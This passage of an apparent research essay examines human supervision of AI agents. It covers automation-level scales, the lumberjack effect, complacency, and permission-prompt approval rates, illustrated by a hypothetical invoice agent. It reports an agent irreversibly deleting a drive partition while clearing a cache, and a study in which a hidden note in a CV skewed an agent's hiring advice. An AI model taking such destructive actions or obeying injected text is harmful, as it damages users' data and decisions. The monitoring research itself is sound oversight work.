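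- **Alternative:** the automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task when it doesn't.
- **Autonomous:** the automation does the task, and the pilot has no means of doing it.

The invoice agent would have several ratings under this scheme. Searching the mailbox would be alternative automation, because the bookkeeper doesn't watch the search and could do it herself. Payments would be closest to supervised automation. The firm could move one task from supervised to alternative and leave the rest unchanged, so separate ratings describe its decisions far better than a single level for the whole agent. Memory is harder to rate, because a note about a supplier's bank account affects searching, matching and paying. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can itself become a risk.

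Jamieson and Skraaning see a drawback in dividing scales this finely. If every function has its own scale, researchers end up describing individual systems and lose the general predictions that made levels attractive to designers. They also list questions that levels don't cover, which they met while planning highly automated nuclear plants. Examples are whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that speaks for the rest, and whether one crew member should handle that exchange or everyone should hear it. The joinery firm faces a version of the second question if the owner agrees prices by phone and only the bookkeeper sees the agent's messages.

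### More automation without less control

Shneiderman objects instead that a single scale from human control to full automation makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. He argues that designers can often provide both, so he puts control and automation on separate axes. Playing the piano involves high human control and little automation. An airbag is highly automated and leaves no time for human control. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise incisions. He wants designers to aim for that combination in complex and poorly understood tasks.

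He also gives an example of automation increasing without a matching increase in human control. Boeing left MCAS, a flight control system, out of the 737 MAX's manual and did not train pilots to override it, because its designers believed it could not fail.

The joinery firm could use the two axes. It could let the agent pay routine invoices unprompted and give the bookkeeper three controls: a spending limit for each supplier, a two-hour delay in which she can cancel any payment, and a list of the agent's notes that she can edit. The agent would do more, and she might have more influence over the firm's payments than when she clicked "approve" forty times a day. The axes also distinguish agents by whether she can read their notes, which the five user roles do not. But Shneiderman illustrates the axes with examples rather than measurements, so two people could easily put the same agent in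 different places.

### The defence of levels

In a 2018 article, David Kaber, who helped write one of the later scales, accepted many of the criticisms of levels but still defended them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, who wrote one of the replies, Kaber considered levels "handy" and the best that human factors researchers could offer designers, and did not want to discard them without a replacement. They answered that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, and that the lack of a better theory is no reason to keep one the evidence doesn't support. Experiments are needed to determine whether levels predict how people perform.

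A scale that predicts poorly can still be useful. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, treated levels as one method among several. At the concept stage, designers would use levels to list feasible ways of dividing the work and to project the outcomes. In detailed design, they would consider a more descriptive version of levels, with fuller projections, alongside other methods. Testing and daily operation would rely mainly on other methods. On this view, the joinery firm should use levels to describe its possible arrangements, but should not choose between them by level alone.

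Kaber's summary of the replies reports Catherine Burns's warning that the approach might be too slow for the pace at which companies now develop systems, a concern that matters more for agents than for aircraft. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Sheridan, who had helped start this line of research, argued in his reply that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be impossible, and that designing large systems will remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". A staged release is a form of trial and error, and it would still need a way to describe each trial.

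The driving levels show that a scale can provide this. Despite his objections, Kaliardos grants that six simple levels may be suitable for description and may help engineers from different disciplines talk about the next generation of cars. Feng and colleagues' roles are starting to serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues adopted them about a year after publication, so a risk officer can now select "approver" on a form without inventing a definition. "Approver" is a useful word for the bookkeeper's role, but it doesn't specify what she needs in order to do the job.

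### Observable, predictable, directable

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues question the use of levels of autonomy to decide which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. They point out that many approaches do this, including supervisory control and adjustable autonomy. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, or how person and machine rely on each other while they work.

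In interdependence analysis, the designer asks who can do each step of a job, who could help, and what each would need from the other. Each party needs to be able to observe the relevant parts of what the other is doing, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct the other to change what it does.

For the £1,840 invoice, the agent can find the order for £1,480 and detect the difference, but it has no record of a phone call in which the owner accepted a higher price. The bookkeeper could find out about the call in a minute, but she has a reason to ask only if the permission prompt shows her both amounts. A prompt that shows only the supplier and the sum has the same levels as one that also shows the order (Level 5 on the 1978 scale and Level 4 among the user roles), although only the second lets her contribute what she can find out.

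The same analysis gives different requirements for each of the three powers.

| Power | What the bookkeeper must be able to observe | What she must be able to predict | What she must be able to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Which note a payment relies on, and where the note came from | What kinds of fact the agent will store | Correct or delete a note before the agent uses it again |
| Self-initiation | What the agent started overnight, and what prompted it | Which events will make it start work | Cancel a task, or rule out that kind of task in future |
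| Long runs | Which entries it has finished, and which rest on a guess | When it will stop and ask | Pause it and correct a category without losing two days' work |

The firm can check each of these before granting the power. It can also distinguish between agents with the same level and powers, for example when two agents have memory but only one shows where its notes came from.

Some critics of levels also object to the idea behind coactive design. Johnson and colleagues want machines to work less like tools and more like teammates. Shneiderman replies that computers are not teammates, and the FAA advises against the word "teaming" because treating automation as a person can mislead people about what it can do. But the table would be the same even if the bookkeeper thought of the agent as a tool.

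The predictions are probably the hardest requirement to meet. The bookkeeper can't predict when the agent will stop and ask without knowing which actions it will treat as important, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can identify those reliably. The method also takes work because, as Kaber notes, it requires data on what the agent can do and a plan of the workflow. The result is a list of requirements for one job at one firm. A lawmaker can write "Level 4 and above" into a rule but could do little with the joinery firm's list. The list also doesn't rank the three powers or set the number of correct payments the firm should see before granting one of them.

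## Does more automation make human supervision worse?

A prompt that shows the bookkeeper both amounts helps only if she still knows the firm's accounts well enough to judge the amounts. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to erode such knowledge. Designers automate the ordinary cases and leave people the rare, hard ones that the machine cannot handle, but people need practice on ordinary cases to be ready for the hard ones.

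Suppose the invoice agent handles 400 routine invoices in a year and passes one to the bookkeeper. The timber merchant has gone out of business, and a liquidator wants the firm to pay what it owes into a new account. When she paid the merchant herself every week, she knew roughly what the firm owed and which deliveries were in dispute. Now she has to work it out from the ledger, and she is slower at that than she used to be because her skill has faded over months of disuse. She has also lost situation awareness, which is a supervisor's knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next. A supervisor can lose it in a single afternoon spent on other work.

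In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies to AI agents, because prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots, including research on people who used them to write essays. Experiments on older kinds of automation test the idea more directly.

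### Eighteen experiments

Human factors researchers predict that as the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less to do while the automation works, but they lose situation awareness and perform worse when it fails (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

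Three of them had tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at 0. They then ranked the same systems by their results, counting two as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. Ranking let them combine experiments that measured different things, such as time to find a fault or accuracy of decisions.

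| Outcome | Experiments | Overall rank correlation with degree of automation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

Performance after failure is how well people did the task by hand after the automation had worked reliably for a while and then broken down completely.

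The correlations are averages of Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. If there are no ties, tau for one experiment is the number of pairs of systems in which the more automated one ranks higher on the outcome, minus the number in which it ranks lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, an experiment with three systems has three pairs. If performance after failure gets worse with each increase in automation, tau is −1. If it gets worse in two pairs and better in the third, tau is −.33.

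Tau describes how consistently an outcome rises or falls, but not by how much. Suppose three groups of bookkeepers have used agents with low, medium and high levels of automation, and each group then processes 20 invoices by hand. They might get 19, 18 and 17 right, or 19, 10 and 1. Both sets of results give a tau of −1 if all the differences are statistically significant. The overall figure of −.337 doesn't mean performance fell by a third, and the joinery firm can't use it to predict how many more mistakes to expect after a step up. An experiment too small to detect a real effect counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero.

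Results varied across the individual experiments. As automation increased, performance after failure fell in five of the nine experiments that measured it, showed almost no relationship to automation in three and improved in one. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, was unaffected in four and improved in two.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The team used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and only the one for routine performance would stay below the usual threshold of .05. The p-value for workload is already above that threshold, and the result may be weaker than reported, because the published t statistic of −1.284 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11. So the meta-analysis gives strong evidence that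 automation helps while it works, and weaker evidence that more automation makes failures harder to handle.

### When the machine chooses the action

The drawbacks of automation seemed to increase sharply when systems selected actions as well as gathering or analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the degree of automation had a correlation of .68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a failure.

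The researchers' explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation first, which prepares them to take over. If the machine chooses, they can skip understanding the situation. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. They also doubted the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best, since each increase seemed to add some risk.

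The −.90 figure is based on little data. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after failure, with correlations of −.816 and −1, and members of the same team ran both. The researchers also identified the boundary after seeing the results, so it is a plausible hypothesis that still needs a separate test.

If the boundary is real, the joinery firm has already crossed it, because its agent proposes each payment. The permission prompt lets the bookkeeper approve or refuse the payment, but she no longer has to work out the right action herself. She would therefore start to lose some skill and awareness while every payment still needed her approval.

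### Professionals in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the 18 experiments tested students on simple laboratory tasks. Only four used other participants, and in one of those, military personnel worked on a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in only one of the four, an experiment with airline pilots. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no significant effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the meta-analysis might support predictions about simple work, but saw little basis for applying it to complex workplaces.

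Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. They followed procedures manually and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario, the crew first tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the crew had to close another valve to isolate it. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a plant disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown.

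More automation had no significant effect on how the crews handled the fault or on their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Results from other nuclear studies are mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes an experiment at a French simulator in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect situation awareness or the handling of failures. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Process experts examined 17 occasions on which operators had probably lost track of the plant, but the expected decline in performance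 did not appear. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures led to good performance and a lower workload but reduced situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning also tried to grade six scenarios from a 1998 nuclear study by level of automation, using records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had replaced them. Different formulas ranked the scenarios differently, and almost any classification was possible. In a laboratory, researchers can set the degree of automation and hold the task constant, but in a working plant the degree of automation is hard to separate from the task.

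### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms of the simulator experiment. The most important was that the researchers had varied how automated the computerised procedures were, but those procedures never failed. The fault was a broken valve in the plant. A correctly working system that helps operators deal with plant faults could reasonably make them better at it. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop working, suggest a wrong step or leave out something critical.

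The joinery firm could face both kinds of failure. If the bank rejects a payment, a well-informed agent can help the bookkeeper find out why. But the agent could also cause the failure itself, by reading a fraudulent email and proposing to pay the wrong account. The simulator experiment is closer to the first case and provides little evidence about the second.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned how the experiment measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and the questionnaire tested only the first kind of knowledge. Their other three criticisms were that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect, that the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the fault, and that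 the analysis gave too little weight to the operators' own views. With more automation, operators reported that they had more difficulty cooperating with the system and felt more out of the loop. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning mark both results as support for the lumberjack model.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to .94, a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were testing for. They still found no effect of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They also pointed out that the meta-analysis itself included indirect measures of situation awareness. They later suggested that the operators' views might reflect unfamiliarity with a new system or a dislike of automation.

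The two researchers resumed the dispute in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), arguing that a very narrow definition of failure limits what models of human performance can explain. They supported this argument with a review of three aviation safety events. Automation can work as designed and still cause an accident if, for example, a faulty sensor gives it false readings. In their own experiment, the stuck valve had also stopped the automated procedure from moving to its next step.

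Mica Endsley, who developed a widely used test of situation awareness, agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the valve fault was a relevant automation failure. But she largely accepted the other four criticisms and added another, that each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios and had probably stopped being surprised after the first. People often miss an automated system's first failure and do better on later ones, so the repetition could have hidden an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews had not simply learned the solution, since some never found it and others took very different lengths of time.

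Endsley also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. By her count, 58% involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness, which shows that the problem affects professionals in real cockpits. The list leaves out flights on which automation worked or prevented an accident, so it cannot show whether the problem becomes more common as automation increases.

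The simulator experiment is good evidence against a universal lumberjack effect. Its crews were professionals doing realistic work, and the larger analysis addressed much of the concern about sample size. Wickens and colleagues' first criticism still matters most for anyone supervising an agent, because the agent can be the source of the error. Both camps want experiments with a wider range of failures. In many existing experiments, the automation suddenly stops or makes errors at random, so participants have little chance to learn where it is unreliable. The bookkeeper, by contrast, might learn that her agent struggles with credit notes and check those more closely.

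### Agents that act

Coding agents in ordinary use are already well past the boundary in the 2014 meta-analysis between analysing information and choosing actions. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, found that in 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

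*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), the first controlled study of developers using coding agents, compared an agent with a copilot, an assistant that offers suggestions and answers questions. The participants already used copilots regularly. The agent reduced the effort they needed and helped with some tasks they might not have completed otherwise, but it was still hard to make sure users understood its behaviour.

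In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured understanding directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses in 50 minutes. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only a few extracts from it. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to add features using the chatbot.

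People who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is conventionally a large effect. They also did slightly better when adding features, but mainly because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot group did better.

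The agent's users could accept or reject each edit, much as the bookkeeper can approve or refuse a payment, but this did not protect their understanding. The problem was not visible in the finished websites. With the agent, students who knew little web programming submitted code as accurate as that of the more skilled students but understood less of it. A firm that judged its supervisors by the quality of the agent's output could miss the same loss.

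A direct test of the lumberjack effect would need to plant an error in the agent's work and measure how well users recovered from it. Neither experiment did this. Balepur and colleagues' last task comes closest, because students had to work without the agent. But they were extending working code, whereas a supervisor after a failure may first have to find out what the agent has done. The experiment also lasted only a couple of hours, so it is better evidence about situation awareness than about skills that fade over months.

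Interviews suggest how supervisors may lose track of what agents are doing in ordinary work. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers struggled to review agent-written code and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers also took an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. These shortcuts save time, but a developer who relies on them may know little about the code when a test misses an error.

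Unlike the older machines, agents can also notice and correct some of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without outside help from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The typical recovery took two steps for each of the three models tested. A supervisor who stepped in at every error would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. But if she waited, she would deal mainly with the errors the agent could not fix. That would recreate Bainbridge's problem, because the machine would make the easy corrections and leave the difficult ones to a person with less practice.

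A supervisor cannot always take over after an agent fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition when it was trying to clear one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In the laboratory experiments, people could resume the task by hand after a failure. When an action can't be undone, a supervisor's chance to stop it beforehand matters more than her skill at recovery.

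Based on the lumberjack effect, the best-supported prediction is therefore that the joinery firm's bookkeeper will do worse if the agent goes offline at the end of a month and she has to process the invoices herself. The firm can't use the effect to estimate how much worse. It can easily check by having her process a batch by hand every few weeks and comparing her speed and accuracy with what they were before the agent arrived.

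It can also act on the finding about choosing actions, even though the evidence is thin. For a sample of invoices, the agent could show her the invoice and the order but withhold its proposal until she has decided whether to pay, query or hold the invoice. She would lose some of the time the agent saves, but she would keep practising the decision that the firm relies on her to make.

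## Do people who approve an agent's actions stop checking them?

A bookkeeper who has kept all her skill can still approve a payment without checking it. Psychologists call this complacency when she checks an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, usually after a long run without errors. If the invoice agent has proposed 300 correct payments in a row, she may stop opening the orders and click "approve" as soon as the prompt appears.

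Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight in a decision. Suppose the bookkeeper does open the order and sees that the amount is £1,480, not the agent's £1,840, but approves the payment because she assumes the agent knows about a price rise. Following wrong advice like this is an error of commission. She would make an error of omission if she overlooked a duplicate invoice because the agent had not flagged it. A prompt that shows both amounts may help a complacent bookkeeper because she no longer has to open the order, but it does little for one who trusts the agent over the order.

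Checking less can be reasonable rather than complacent if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose one payment in 200 is wrong and a wrong payment costs the firm £300 on average. Each unchecked payment then carries an expected loss of £1.50, while a two-minute check by a reviewer paid £20 an hour costs about 67p, so the reviewer should check. If only one payment in 2,000 is wrong, the expected loss is 15p, and the reviewer could reasonably use the two minutes for something else. Judging whether reviewers are complacent therefore requires knowing the agent's error rate as well as their checking habits, but research on AI agents has mostly measured the habits.

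### Steady automation and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either low or high for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest.

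After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied. For some of them, that reliability was constantly low, so consistent automation may lead to complacency even when it performs poorly. When participants only had to watch the system, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied.

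The single-task result suggests that complacency depends on competition for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded the same in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found complacency in both experts and novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also argued that attention is central to automation bias, because a person can look at contrary evidence without taking it in.

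The joinery firm's bookkeeper also has competing work, because the agent's prompts arrive while she is running the payroll or answering the phone. But participants in the 1993 study could ignore the automated task altogether, whereas a permission prompt stops the agent until she responds. Having to respond might lead her to check the action, or she might approve it without checking.

### One dangerous command

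In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, its form of automatic approval, the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first compared auto mode with approval by people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew the study was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

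A seeded fault is an error planted on purpose. Researchers know which prompt the supervisor should have refused, so they can measure the supervisor's detection rate. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, so readers can calculate how many both caught and how many both missed.

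| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the tester or the check had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. At their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. People might add more if they saw only the few requests the check was unsure about and had time to read them.

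Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, the figure was about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like growing complacency, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Some of the drop could have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who had clicked fastest from the start. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They had not yet seen a long run of harmless commands in that session, so they must have already had a habit of approving commands or had some other reason.

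The setting may have been one such reason, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Someone who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted fault, so the study can't show whether a minority were reliably careful or everyone was careful occasionally. That difference matters to a firm with a single bookkeeper. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had an interest in the outcome. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 13.6% against 89%, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of the share of faults any particular supervisor would catch.

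People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent as it took 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven actions.

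Yan described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. Participants also had grounds to refuse more than a third of the requests, which gave them a reason to keep reading. A tester looking for one bad command among dozens of good ones had far less reason to keep reading. The two rates also measure different things, because a participant who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, whereas few people want a dangerous command.

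*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to automation bias. In the study, 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a job applicant's CV skewed the agent's advice on whom to hire, though participants could read the CVs themselves. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% were confident that they could perceive the risks of AI. Technical experts were often more susceptible than others, in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent. The warnings that worked interrupted people and made checking quick.

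### What a 97% approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97% of prompts were harmless, so this figure alone is not evidence of complacency. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click by reflex, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes to "approval fatigue". The experiment with testers makes this interpretation more plausible, because people in it approved commands they should have refused.

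Developers also admit to approving actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions. For instance, an agent that reads a file of passwords can expose them without changing a line of code.

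In the survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices reported approving actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy use could explain this if the people who rely most on agents both hear of more incidents and have more prompts to review. The survey data can't show whether that is the case, and they depend on people describing their own habits accurately.

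Some prompts contain too little information to be worth reading carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that users' review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The bookkeeper would face the same difficulty with a prompt that read "run the month-end batch". Studying it would not tell her whom the firm was about to pay, so it would be wrong to call her complacent for approving it quickly.

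### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests a possible remedy, which is to ask people only about a few large decisions.

The 39% shows that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. But they may disagree because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger, and nobody tested this by planting a dangerous step in the plans. Plans are also easier to understand than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most informative displays, such as plan outlines, accompany the rarest kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt shows one command. The difference between 39% and 3% could therefore come from how often people are asked,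 what they are shown, or how many of the requests deserve a refusal.

Yan's experiment gives some idea of what happens when people get fewer prompts with the same descriptions. For one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 54% of the seven, which was no improvement on the 60% blocked by participants who were asked about all 18 actions.

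A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the unwanted ones. The two approval rates are not quite comparable, because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the people who did see them were more permissive. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that people check more carefully when they get fewer prompts.

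People who approve larger decisions also see less of how the agent carries them out. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a system that shows its plan, lets users edit it and asks before taking irreversible actions. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

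Participants in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was "reasonable". The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only twelve participants, the test could not rule out a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is a concern for anyone who plans to replace prompts with a clear summary, because a plan that reads well may reassure people about work they have not checked.

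If the joinery firm's agent asked once a week to pay all routine invoices, the bookkeeper could notice a disputed delivery on the list that she might miss in 40 separate prompts. She would be no more likely to notice a wrong account number on one of the invoices. Approving the plan lets her check what the agent intends to do, but the firm would need another way to check the payments themselves, such as a rule that blocks payments to any account not already on file.

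### What experienced users do

Experienced users let an agent run without manual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions from before automatic approval became the default, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

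The rise in approval without checks is consistent with complacency. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of method: experienced users stop approving each action and watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for that view than it first seems. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing one, so they have little need to interrupt. Without approval prompts, they have to interrupt to object. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the total number of objections stayed the same or fell. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. People also often interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In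 Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the product's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after ten. Both readings fit the figures, because usage records show when people stepped in but not what they missed. Deliberately planting faults in both kinds of session could help show which reading is right.

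Even if Anthropic is right about programmers, watching the agent and interrupting it may not suit the joinery firm. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because programmers can test and review code before releasing it. A bookkeeper who interrupts the agent just after it has paid a fraudster is too late to stop the payment.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers over time, each of whom had judged at least ten pieces of code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

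Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers whose trust was well founded would approve more but inspect just as closely, and so would not comment less. But better code attracts fewer comments however closely someone reads it, and a reviewer who has learned that an agent rarely errs has good reason to spend less time on its code. The agents received updates during the study that could have improved their code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of whether it improved.

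Improvement in the agents doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Better agents should have raised approval for new and experienced reviewers alike, but approval followed the number of reviews a person had done much more closely than the calendar date. The study is therefore good evidence that experience makes people more willing to approve agents' work, though it doesn't show whether they are wrong to approve more of it.

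### Approvals as a record of the agent's work

A firm that counts approvals to decide whether to give an agent more autonomy may underestimate the agent's error rate, because the count includes errors the reviewer missed. Suppose the agent got eight of its last 400 payments wrong, and the bookkeeper caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers. She would have refused about one payment, and the firm would have put the error rate at 0.25% when it was 2%. If she checks less carefully, the agent's record looks better, and the case for letting it pay without her seems stronger.

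For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people examined an agent's work depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Fatigue also makes an option to turn off the requests more appealing.

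The joinery firm could measure how often the bookkeeper catches errors by planting some itself. Every few weeks, the owner could slip in an invoice that does not match its order, after making sure that it cannot be paid even if she approves it, and note whether she refuses it. She should know that he does this, but not when. The tests might also help to keep her attentive. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people caught more automation failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, though the study did not include planted faults.

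## Can a supervisor or an agent lose track of the mode it is in?

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a system is in, so that the system's behaviour, or the effect of one's own command, is unexpected. For example, a bookkeeper may believe that the invoice agent asks before every payment, when the owner has switched it to a mode in which it asks only above £500. If she sees no prompts all morning, she concludes that it has paid nobody, though it may have paid smaller invoices. Checking each prompt carefully wouldn't help her, because the agent doesn't prompt her about those payments.

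Typing a password with caps lock on is an everyday example of a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, treats such errors as a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the person loses track of the current setting and the machine responds to the same input differently depending on that setting.

### Modes in the cockpit

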